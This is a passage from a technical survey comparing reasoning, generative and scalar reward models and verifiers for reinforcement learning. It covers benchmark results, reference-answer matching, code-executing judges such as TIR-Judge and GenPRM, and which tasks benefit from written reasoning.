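| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, one sample | Gemma 2 | 86.0% | 72.7% | 69.0% |
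| J1-70B | Llama 3.3 | 93.3% | 82.7% | – |
| RM-R1-32B | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 90.9% | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| RRM-32B | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 91.2% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| Branch-and-Rethink-14B | Qwen3 | 92.1% | 85.9% | 74.7% |
| F/S-RM-8B | Qwen3 | 91.9% | 88.2% | – |

By these figures, an 8B model from 2026 beats 32B models from a year earlier on RM-Bench. Some of that improvement surely comes from Qwen3, which is newer than the other starting models. The 8B version of Branch-and-Rethink also starts from Qwen3, so comparing it with F/S-RM is fairer. It scored 85.0% on RM-Bench, 3.2 points below F/S-RM.

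When Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts to the 8B J1, its RM-Bench score fell from 73.4% to 70.8% and its JudgeBench score rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. If their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, the penalty doesn't change the advantages as long as every output is either right or wrong. Differences of two or three points may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

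Published scores for the same model can differ by much more. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which adds a reward for rationale quality, lists RRM-32B at 73.1% on RM-Bench, 11 points below the figure Jiao and colleagues give. Both papers list 83.9% for RM-R1. A builder choosing between released models should run them on the same pairs with the prompts their developers recommend.

Wu and colleagues also test Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong scalar model built on Qwen3-8B as well. It scored higher than F/S-RM on RewardBench (with 93.7%) and JudgeBench (73.4%), but not on RM-Bench (82.6%). However, it was trained on 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many examples as F/S-RM used. Training a model to reason before its verdict may be most useful to developers who have only a few thousand good labels.

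## Giving the judge a reference answer or tools

The models in the last section can use only the prompt, the response and what they learned in training. Longer reasoning does little to help a judge that can't solve the problem, miscounts, or never learned the relevant fact. A developer can fill these gaps by showing the judge a reference answer, letting it run code, or connecting it to a search engine.

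### Comparing a response with a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer only has to check whether the response's answer means the same thing, rather than work out whether it is right. The prompt in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer. The judge must write "YES" if the two answers match and "NO" if they don't or if the response is unclear, with no explanation.

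When answers are short, an ordinary program can match them to the reference, but it needs a rule for every way of writing the same thing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of 0.5π and 90°, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". They tested three popular programs on maths solutions from a 32B reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average. This fell to 78% on a harder maths dataset, and one of the programs accepted only 47% on general science questions.

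In reinforcement learning, correct solutions that the programs reject earn the same reward as wrong ones. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so the problem is likely to grow as the policy improves.

Whether an answer matches the reference can depend on the question. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are equivalent if the question allows rounding but not if it asks for an exact value. Their system collects such assumptions about equivalence from a verifier's recurring errors. It turns them into code or prompt instructions only if replaying earlier cases produces no new mistakes.

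Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of verifier. A program checks every answer first, and a small language model rechecks only the ones the program rejects. This accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers and kept precision above 98%. A 7B policy trained with the combination averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the program alone, but training took 25.7% longer. The combination is a sensible default for maths with short answers.

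### A trained verifier for many subjects

Su and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning in subjects such as medicine, law and economics, where fewer than half of their exam questions had an answer that a program could easily match. Even the reference answers to their school maths problems averaged 34 to 54 words, because many included explanations or several sub-answers.

To train a verifier, Su and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on a 7B policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and saved 160,000 of the judge's verdicts. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give the same verdicts, without rationales. Because the policy was still changing, the judged solutions varied in quality and formatting, which they think makes the verifier more robust.

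The verifier can give a reward of 1 or 0, or a "soft" reward based on its confidence:

r = p(YES) if the verdict is "YES"

r = 1 − p(NO) if the verdict is "NO"

If nearly all the probability falls on these two words, both lines give p(YES). The soft reward is therefore the 2024 scoring rule with a reference answer added to the prompt. A "YES" with a probability of 0.7 receives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1.

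The table gives the accuracy of the trained policies on the multi-subject exam questions, with one column for each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. The policy scored 15.0% before training.

| Source of the reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 1 or 0 | 24.2% | 25.0% | 26.3% |
| Trained verifier, 1 or 0 | 27.3% | 29.1% | 28.1% |
| Trained verifier, soft | 31.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |

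The verifier outperformed the program with all three algorithms, but the soft reward helped with only two. On maths, the verifier led the program by about 4 to 6 points, and the soft reward barely changed accuracy or slightly lowered it. Su and colleagues suggest that matching maths answers is easy enough for the verifier to be nearly certain each time.

As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, multi-subject accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the program.

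These results probably overstate the verifier's advantage over a well-written program. The program in this experiment only checked whether the reference text appeared in the response, which rarely works for a 40-word reference. The 72B model that supplied the verifier's training labels also graded the final tests, though it agreed closely with GPT-4o.

A separate comparison in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports the main finding. On VerifyBench, a set of answers with human-checked labels, Su and colleagues' verifier scored 95.0%, while math-verify, one of the programs that Huang and colleagues tested, scored 67.0%. On a harder version of VerifyBench, the verifier scored 82.5% and math-verify scored 76.0%.

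### False matches and wrong references

Reference-based verifiers have sometimes accepted responses with no content. To fix this, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples labeled "NO" to the 160,000 used to train Su and colleagues' verifier. Each new example was a model-written solution cut off after its first sentence, which usually just announces the task. They fine-tuned the same 7B model on the enlarged set. The table shows how often three versions of that model accepted empty responses across five test sets.

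| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Without verifier training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| With the 20,000 added examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Training on ordinary judgments had already removed most of the errors, and the added examples removed most of the rest. On VerifyBench, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on the standard set and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the hard set, so the new verifier had not simply become stricter with all answers.

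Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce false acceptances. When Zhao and colleagues had untrained judges write five rationales and vote, the average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for a 72B model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B one. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better on maths, cutting the 72B model's rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%, but on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Without the question, the judge also cannot settle cases like 1 + π.

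A wrong reference does more damage than a missed match. Suppose that the right answer is 12 but the key says 15, and that six of eight sampled solutions end in 12 and two in 15. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the GRPO advantages are

solutions ending in 15: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

solutions ending in 12: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

When the reference answer is wrong, the policy learns to give that wrong answer, and a more accurate verifier rewards the mistake more consistently. A developer can find some of these cases by looking for prompts where most solutions agree with each other but not with the reference.

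References can also be incomplete. Su and colleagues made their exam questions by removing the wrong options from multiple-choice questions. A question with only one right option may have several good answers once the other options are gone, but the verifier will accept only the one in the key.

### Settling a judgment by running code

Many requests have no reference answer but do contain something a program can check. In an example from *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away. It must be in English, entirely in capitals, and contain the letter O at least 40 times.

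Qwen3-8B, judging without tools, counted the Os in each response line by line. It found one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. It then added up its line counts for response A incorrectly, getting 23 instead of 26, and got 20 for response B. It concluded that both responses failed and chose B for having more Os, although by its totals A had more. It also said B was all in capitals, but B contains "remember" in lower case.

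Xu and colleagues' trained judge, TIR-Judge, wrote a short Python script instead. In simplified form, it ran two checks on each response:

| Check | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| `response.count("O")` | 58 | 60 |
| `response == response.upper()` | True | False |

Both responses have enough Os, but only A is entirely in capitals, so the judge chose A. The count in the written rationale was wrong. Counting letters is hard for a language model because it processes text as tokens, but to write the script it only has to identify what to count.

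### How TIR-Judge learns to use code

TIR-Judge alternates between reasoning and running code. At step k it writes some reasoning r_k and a script c_k, and a Python interpreter returns the output o_k. The judge reads everything so far before it continues:

(r_k, c_k) ~ J(prompt, responses, r₁, c₁, o₁, …, r_{k−1}, c_{k−1}, o_{k−1})

o_k = output of running c_k

It can do this up to three times before giving its verdict. If a script fails, the judge receives only the last line of the error message, which keeps the text short.

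Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 26,000 examples, using a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which the verdicts are all right or all wrong. They masked the interpreter's output so that it didn't count towards the training loss. The model didn't write those tokens, and training on them could teach it to memorise particular outputs.

The reward combines three checks, each worth 1 or 0. R_c is 1 for a correct verdict, R_f is 1 for the right format, and R_t is 1 if the code runs without errors and stays within three calls. The total is

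R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × [R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

where the square brackets equal 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict earns 1 if everything else is in order and 0.1 if it isn't, while a wrong verdict always earns 0. For safety and general chat prompts, R_f also requires the judge to use no tools, so a correct verdict that follows a needless script earns only 0.1.

A correct verdict with faulty code earns a reward of 0.1, but training can still discourage it almost as much as a wrong verdict. Suppose a group of eight has four correct verdicts with clean code, two correct verdicts with faulty code and two wrong verdicts. The average reward is 0.525, and the advantages are about +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10, respectively.

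Training can start in two ways. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitates about 10,000 successful judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had a code interpreter. TIR-Judge-Zero starts with reinforcement learning and then imitates its own successful judgments, keeping one per prompt and preferring short ones with few tool calls. It then goes through reinforcement learning again, and the cycle runs twice. TIR-Judge-Zero matched or beat TIR-Judge-Distill on most benchmarks, so the method doesn't need a stronger teacher.

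### What code adds, and where it gets in the way

The table compares 8B judges on the checkable part of PPE and on IFBench, which tests whether judges can tell how well a response follows instructions. Pointwise judges get half credit for ties.

| Judge | PPE, pairwise | PPE, pointwise | IFBench, pairwise | IFBench, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no code | 65.5% | 61.1% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
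| Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | 65.7% | 56.7% | 52.5% | 27.1% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 75.7% | 70.3% | 68.9% | 66.8% |

Giving an untrained model an interpreter did not improve its best result and made the other three worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, gained 3.2 points on PPE as a pairwise judge but lost 3.3 on RewardBench. Xu and colleagues found that it sometimes made so many calls that it reached the limit before finishing its judgment. The penalty for extra calls and the rule against tools in chat are meant to prevent this.

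The last row of the table reflects both training and tools. To separate their effects, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with code execution was consistently more accurate than this text-only judge on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

Comparing TIR-Judge with RRM-32B, a text-only model four times its size, shows where code matters most. These are pairwise scores on the five parts of PPE:

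| Task | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 80.8% | 60.2% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 58.5% | 68.4% |
| Average | 75.7% | 75.3% |

The averages are nearly equal only because TIR-Judge is 20.6 points ahead on checkable instructions. Its training data included about 3,000 examples of similar instructions, which probably contributed to that lead. It trails on everything else, including by almost 10 points in science. An interpreter makes sense for judging responses to prompts with many word limits and formatting rules, but a larger model may help more with judging science.

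Surprisingly, TIR-Judge doesn't win on programming, where running the code seems the obvious check. One possible reason is that the judge has to write its own tests, which requires knowing the correct output.

### Checking each step with code

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied code execution to process reward models. For each step, it writes an analysis and a Python script, reads the script's output, and gives its verdict. The score is the probability of "Yes", usually averaged over several attempts.

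The researchers estimated a label for every step by sampling continuations and comparing how often they reached the right answer:

P = success rate after the step / success rate before it

GenPRM labelled a step as correct if P, the success rate after the step divided by the success rate before it, was at least 0.8. If the success rate drops from 60% to 30%, P is 0.5 and the step counts as wrong. The simpler rule, which accepts any step from which the right answer is still reachable, would count it as correct. GenPRM's F1 on ProcessBench was 75.2 with the new labels and 73.2 with the simpler rule.

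QwQ-32B then wrote the analyses and scripts. A solution stayed in the training set only if a language model's judgment of every step agreed with these labels. This filter removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 examples.

The next table shows how much each part contributed to the 7B model's F1 on ProcessBench, with eight votes per step. The first row shows a separate model trained on the same labels to give its verdict directly.

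| What the model does before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Writes and runs code | 66.5 |
| Writes an analysis | 79.3 |
| Writes an analysis and code, without running it | 79.9 |
| Writes an analysis and code, and runs it | 80.5 |

Written reasoning added 19.3 points, and code added only 1.2 more. Code can recheck a calculation, but many errors in competition maths are in the argument, such as a missed case or a theorem that doesn't apply. Using all its votes, the 7B model beat a 72B scalar model (78.3) but not QwQ-32B itself, which scored 83.7 with only a prompt.

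A script can also be wrong without producing an error. In the capital-letters example, a script that counted lower-case "o" would run and find no Os in response A. TIR-Judge's reward wouldn't penalise this if the verdict was right, because R_t checks only that the code runs. Tests for programs can similarly reject good code because an expected output is wrong, or accept bad code because they leave out the difficult inputs.

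A script is also weak confirmation of an analysis when the same model wrote both, because running it catches arithmetic errors but not a misreading of the question. In the cable bill problem from the 2024 verifier paper, a judge that overlooked the word "each" would write a script that computes 10 × 0.8, and the result would match its wrong answer of $8.

### Looking up facts

Running code doesn't help a judge with facts it never learned. On RewardBench 2, the 8B TIR-Judge-Zero read all four responses together and scored 73.4% overall, compared with 76.5% for the much larger Claude Opus 4. TIR-Judge-Zero led on maths by 84.1% to 74.9% but trailed on factual accuracy by 64.8% to 82.7%.

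Search could narrow that gap, but it has much less evidence behind it than code does. Findeis and others (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, gave judges web search and code execution and found consistent gains, though the size of the gains depended on the task. RetrievalPRM, a step-by-step maths verifier in the GenPRM comparison, looks up similar problems and their solution steps instead of facts. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 65.8, almost 10 points below a single attempt by GenPRM.

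Fetching documents is slow. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a system that checks whether the papers cited in a manuscript support its claims. A search-based judge would have to do the same kind of checking, though this system isn't a reward model. In tests on eight manuscripts, retrieving the papers took 35% to 91% of the running time, mainly because of download times and limits on outside services.

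Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of judgments, so delays like these would be a serious obstacle. A developer could fetch documents once for each prompt and reuse them for every response in the group, but responses that make different claims may need different documents. The documents can also be wrong or out of date, and can then mislead the judge as a wrong reference answer would, although the judge can search again and compare sources.

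## Which tasks gain accuracy from reasoning

Reference answers and tools help only where there is something to compare, run or look up. For other tasks, a builder has to decide whether written reasoning alone improves the verdicts enough to be worth using, which depends heavily on the type of task. In one well-controlled experiment, having an 8B judge reason before giving its verdict raised accuracy by 19 points on reasoning problems and about one point on chat, and made no real difference on knowledge questions.

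### What to hold fixed

Many published tables compare a reasoning reward model with a scalar one that differs in starting model, training data and form of verdict. Any of these differences can shift accuracy by several points. On RM-Bench's maths section, the 70B scalar model INF-ORM scores 65.6%. The 8B model F/S-RM, which can judge with or without a rationale, scores 75.7% without one. Neither model writes any reasoning in this comparison, so the 10-point gap must have other causes, probably including F/S-RM's newer starting model, Qwen3.

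A fair test gives both judges the same starting model and the same labelled pairs, and asks both for the same kind of verdict. Here is how some comparisons between models from earlier sections measure up:

| Comparison | Starting model | Training data | Form of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM with and without a rationale | Same | Same pairs | Same |
| RRM and DirectJudge | Same | Same pairs | Same |
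| RM-R1 and its version trained on bare verdicts | Same | Same pairs, but only RM-R1 learns from distilled rationales | Same |
| F/S-RM and Skywork-Reward-V2 | Same | Different | Different |
| RM-R1 and older scalar models | Different | Different, with some overlap | Different |

### One model with reasoning on and off

Wu and colleagues ran F/S-RM in both modes on the same test pairs:

| Task | 8B, verdict only | 8B, reasoning first | Gain at 8B | Gain at 4B |
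|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% | +19.0 | +10.2 |
| RM-Bench maths | 75.7% | 89.4% | +13.7 | +14.1 |
| JudgeBench coding | 67.9% | 81.0% | +13.1 | +4.7 |
| RM-Bench code | 64.9% | 75.8% | +10.9 | +4.1 |
| JudgeBench maths | 78.4% | 82.1% | +3.7 | +6.7 |
| RM-Bench safety | 93.1% | 94.5% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| RM-Bench chat | 82.7% | 83.9% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| JudgeBench knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% | −0.7 | −5.6 |

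The reasoning mode had its own reinforcement-learning stage, so the gains include the effect of that training. Some of the test sets are also small. JudgeBench has 42 coding pairs, each judged in both orders, so the 13.1-point gain on coding is about 11 of 84 verdicts.

The pattern is slightly different on RewardBench, where adding a rationale raised F/S-RM's accuracy at 8B by 6.3 points on ordinary chat, 5.7 on reasoning, 3.2 on safety and 0.8 on hard chat. The gain on ordinary chat is large mainly because F/S-RM scored only 88.1% there without a rationale, while most scalar models score above 95%.

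Reasoning also makes many correct verdicts wrong. On JudgeBench, it corrected 180 of 700 verdicts and made 127 wrong. On RewardBench, it corrected 671 and made 402 wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute the new errors to overthinking and to misleading features in the reasoning. Chance probably accounts for some of them too, since two runs of the reasoning mode would disagree on some pairs.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found similar patterns by examining individual cases. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, as in maths and coding. On factual recall and short answers, judges with and without reasoning usually agreed. In some cases, the judge considered irrelevant factors in its rationale and made a worse judgment as a result.

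Reasoning also seems to help on legal tasks. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese-language test of legal preferences, switched reasoning on and off in models that allow it and compared separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the others. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, and the language the model reasoned in made no consistent difference.

### RM-R1's results by domain

RM-R1 shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results on the four sections of RM-Bench.

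| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-32B, from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 95.4% |
| RM-R1-32B, from Qwen2.5 Instruct | 75.3% | 80.2% | 66.8% | 93.9% |
| RM-R1-7B, from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 64.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% | 85.3% |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5 Instruct | 66.6% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 71.6% | 73.9% | 63.7% | 91.3% |
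| INF-ORM-70B, scalar | 66.3% | 65.6% | 56.8% | 94.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (2024), scalar | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% |

Chen and colleagues report previous best results of 73% in maths and 63% in code, which match Gemini's scores. The stronger 32B model beats Gemini by 17.9 points in maths and 10.4 in code, but by only 2.6 in chat. In safety, it scores slightly below a scalar model a quarter of its size.

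These models differ in almost everything, so the table can't show how much of the lead comes from reasoning. The two 32B versions of RM-R1 differ mainly in that one started from a model DeepSeek had already trained to reason. That version scores 11.6 points higher in maths and 7.3 higher in code, but 1.1 lower in chat. Much of RM-R1's strength in maths therefore seems to come from a starting model that was already good at maths.

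The fairer comparison with bare verdicts complicates the picture. Chen and colleagues trained the 32B Qwen2.5 model on about 9,000 pairs, once with distilled rationales and once with only the verdicts:

| Training on 9,000 pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Rationales and verdicts | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

The largest gain is on RMB, which is surprising given F/S-RM's small gain on RM-Bench chat. This may be because the judge learned what makes a good everyday response from rationales written by Claude and o3, which it couldn't learn from a bare label. Learning another language model's criteria may especially help on RMB because GPT-4 labelled it.

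### Why some verdicts can be worked out

In maths, a judge can solve the problem itself and see which response agrees. Let f be its accuracy without reasoning and s the share of problems it can solve. If solving a problem always leads to the right verdict, and the judge otherwise falls back on its first impression, then

accuracy with reasoning = s + (1 − s) × f

gain = s × (1 − f)

With f = 0.65, a judge that can solve 60% of the problems reaches 86% accuracy, while one that can solve 10% reaches only 68.5%. The gain is also small when f is already high, as in safety. The formula slightly overstates the gain from reasoning because it assumes that a failed attempt never spoils a good first impression. It also fits questions of fact poorly, because a judge that doesn't know a fact usually has nothing to derive it from.

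When a comparison depends on taste, the judge has no correct solution to work out. Suppose response A is ahead by 2 points on warmth, while B is ahead by 1 point on completeness and 1 on formatting. A person who cares mostly about warmth will choose A. A judge that weighs the three criteria equally finds a tie, and if it adds a fourth on which B is slightly better, B wins. In this case, a longer rationale that considers more criteria predicts the person's choice less well.

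Preference labels also limit how accurate any judge can be. If 70% of people prefer A and the label comes from one randomly chosen person, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will match the label only 70% of the time.

### Broad and deep reasoning

The kind of reasoning also matters. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on two kinds of rationale. In broad rationales, the judge assesses the responses against many criteria, while in deep ones it solves the task first and then assesses the responses on a few criteria. Their combined model, Mix-GRM, learns to use both.

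They built the training rationales as follows:

1. A language model splits ordinary rationales into units, each with a principle such as accuracy, a judgment on that principle and a small verdict.
2. For a broad rationale, it pools the units from several rationales of the same pair, merges duplicates and drops the rarest principles.
3. For a deep rationale, it first solves the task. It then keeps up to three principles and rewrites the judgments with the solution in view.
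4. Mix-GRM imitates broad rationales for preference tasks and deep ones for correctness tasks, using 9,000 examples in total. GRPO then trains it on 21,000 pairs, with a reward that depends only on the verdict.

The comparison includes three other versions of the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base, trained using only ordinary, only broad or only deep rationales. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, whose questions are sorted into preference and correctness.

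| Rationales | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed (Mix-GRM) | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After imitation, compared with ordinary rationales, broad rationales raise accuracy by 1.1 points on preference tasks and lower it by 2.0 on correctness tasks. Deep rationales lower accuracy by 2.3 points on preference tasks and raise it by 0.6 on correctness tasks.

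Two of the paper's examples show how this happens. In one, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one response is in English. The deep judge concentrates on the history and picks the English response, while the broad judge includes language among its criteria and picks the Japanese one. In the other, a user asks which of several chemical reactions is most likely. One response correctly says that zinc will displace silver, while a longer one claims that magnesium will displace potassium. The broad judge prefers the longer response because it discusses every option, but the deep judge works out the answer and rejects the longer response.

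After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the deep judge catches up with the broad one on preference and still leads it by 6.2 points on correctness. Extra length does not explain the deep judge's advantage, because broad rationales were longer on average (824 tokens versus 702). Deep rationales are therefore probably the better choice for a developer who can train only one kind.

The deep judge's average score on preference questions hides differences between benchmarks. The deep judge scores 5.5 points higher than the broad judge on RM-Bench's preference questions but 3.8 points lower on RMB's. This may be because a rejected response on RM-Bench can contain a plain error, as in the Schrödinger's cat example, so checking facts helps even in chat.

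GRPO also raised the share of test questions on which Mix-GRM used the intended kind of rationale, from 73% after imitation to 95%, although the reward had no term for the form of the rationale.

Mix-GRM averaged 79.4% across the five benchmarks, 2.9 points above the best rival (an 8B scalar model from Skywork) and 2.5 points above the version with ordinary rationales. The paper's headline lead of 8.2% over other open models is measured against the average of seven rivals.

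### Judging creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests taste more directly with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of subjective preferences about writing. Prompted language models averaged 53.9%, barely above chance, and trained reward models averaged 58.2%. Prompted models with explicit reasoning did no better than those without it (the correlation between reasoning and accuracy was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero).

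Yet the best result came from a reasoning reward model, the 7B RM-R1 trained from Qwen2.5 Instruct. It scored 81.8% on the English pairs, 13.1 points above the best prompted model. RM-R1 writes a rubric for each chat request, which might suit creative writing, but it also trained on tens of thousands of preference pairs. Without a version trained to give only verdicts, we can't tell whether the rubrics or the training data raised its score. Turning on reasoning in a general model is unlikely, by itself, to make it better at judging creative writing.

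### Better data instead of reasoning

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides the strongest evidence against reasoning by default. It introduced eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. People checked part of the data, and language models guided by their labels checked the rest. The paper reports that the 1.7B model beat the best earlier 70B reward model on average over seven benchmarks.

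The 8B version built on Qwen3 roughly matches J1-70B, a reasoning model almost nine times its size, on RewardBench and RM-Bench. It beats J1-70B by 13.4 points on JudgeBench, although that benchmark's rule about response order can favour scalar models.

F/S-RM starts from the same Qwen3 models, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what data and reasoning each contribute. These are averages over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

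| Judge | Training examples | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM, verdict only | 20,000 | 76.9% | 77.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 20 million or more | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| F/S-RM, reasoning first | 20,000 | 81.5% | 84.2% |

At 8B, the larger dataset adds about 5.6 points and reasoning adds about 6.6. The first figure is less certain because the scalar model also uses a different form of verdict. None of these models combines reasoning with the larger dataset, so it is unclear how large the combined gain would be.

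Jiao and colleagues conclude that scalar models plateau on tasks that need reasoning, based partly on INF-ORM's 70.9% on RM-Bench. Their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8B model scores almost 12 points higher, so better data and newer starting models could evidently still improve scalar models substantially. F/S-RM with reasoning still leads the Skywork model by 5.6 points on RM-Bench. Of the three benchmarks used here for RM-R1, RM-Bench has the highest share of maths and code.

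### How large the judge has to be

Jiao and colleagues also write that reasoning brings clear gains only in models above 14 billion parameters. Older 7B reasoning judges do trail scalar models of similar size. In the Mix-GRM paper's tests, the better 7B RM-R1 model averaged 70.1% and JudgeLRM averaged 68.8%, while Skywork's 8B scalar model averaged 76.5%.

A small reasoning judge is already better on some tasks, though the overall averages don't show it. On RM-Bench, the 7B RM-R1 built on DeepSeek's model beats the 2024 Skywork model by 23.3 points in maths but loses by 5.5 points in chat and 10.4 in safety.

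Results from more recent starting models cast doubt on the 14B threshold. Jiao and colleagues' own 8B judge averages 82.6% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, above every scalar model in their table. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 10 points, and giving the non-thinking models examples or rubrics generally didn't close the gap.

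The gain from reasoning also depends on model size. F/S-RM gained an average of 4.6 points from reasoning at 4B and 6.6 at 8B, and in code the 8B model gained more than twice as much as the 4B model. Chen and colleagues found that RM-R1's training improved larger models more, in relative terms, although they tested only three sizes. For a small judge, it makes sense to start with a model that can already solve the kind of problem it will judge.

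### Choosing by task

A builder can test a hybrid model on a few hundred labelled pairs from the intended task, with reasoning on and off, and count how many verdicts reasoning corrects and how many it makes wrong. If it corrects 30 out of 400 and makes 18 wrong, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. But even if each of those 48 changes were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so confirming a gain of this size would take more test pairs.

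| Task | Where to start | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and logic without a reference answer | A reasoning judge that solves the problem first | Gains of 4 to 19 points in the same 8B model |
| Code | A reasoning judge, preferably 8B or larger | Gains of 11 to 13 points at 8B, but only 4 to 5 at 4B |
| Questions of fact | A more knowledgeable model, or search | No gain from reasoning at 8B and a loss at 4B |
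| Safety | A scalar model | Gains of 1 to 3 points; an 8B scalar model matches RM-R1-32B |
| Everyday requests | A scalar model if there is plenty of good data, otherwise a judge trained on rationales | Mixed: about 1 point on RM-Bench chat, but 5 to 7 on RMB |
| Creative writing | A judge trained on preferences, checked against the intended readers | No advantage for prompted reasoning, but RM-R1-7B did best |
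| Legal answers | A reasoning judge, after a trial | Reasoning usually helps on one Chinese benchmark |
| A mixture of preference and correctness | A judge trained on both broad and deep rationales | 3 points above ordinary rationales after GRPO |

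## Transfer to new domains and resistance to superficial cues

A reward model in use encounters prompts, languages and writing styles that were rare or absent in its training data. The evidence indicates that reasoning helps a judge transfer to problems it can work out, but helps much less with unfamiliar preferences or scoring formats. This is a narrower claim than the one in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which lists better performance on unfamiliar data as a usual advantage of generative reward models over scalar ones.

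### Three kinds of model, one set of preferences

In an early test in October 2024, Mahan and colleagues trained three models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: a scalar model, a generative model that names the better response without a rationale, and a reasoning model (the DPO version of their STaR loop). They trained all three on the same preference pairs, once with UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, and once with UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic.

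The first two results columns in the table show results after training on UltraFeedback, and the last two show results after training on UltraInteract. The paper gives two figures for the untrained judge on RewardBench.

| Judge | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench, overall | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | RewardBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
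| Direct verdict | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

The scalar model trained on UltraInteract did very well on held-out pairs but worse than guessing on RewardBench's maths and code. Keeping the layer that predicts words raised accuracy there by more than 20 points, and reasoning added another 16.4, so both mattered. (The scalar model also scores responses one at a time while the others compare two, which may explain some of the first gain.)

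The case for reasoning is weaker after training on UltraFeedback. The reasoning model led the direct one by 3.0 points, mostly because of safety, where it scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best trained model without reasoning. Voting over 32 rationales added 3.8 points, so with a single rationale the two models would have been roughly level.

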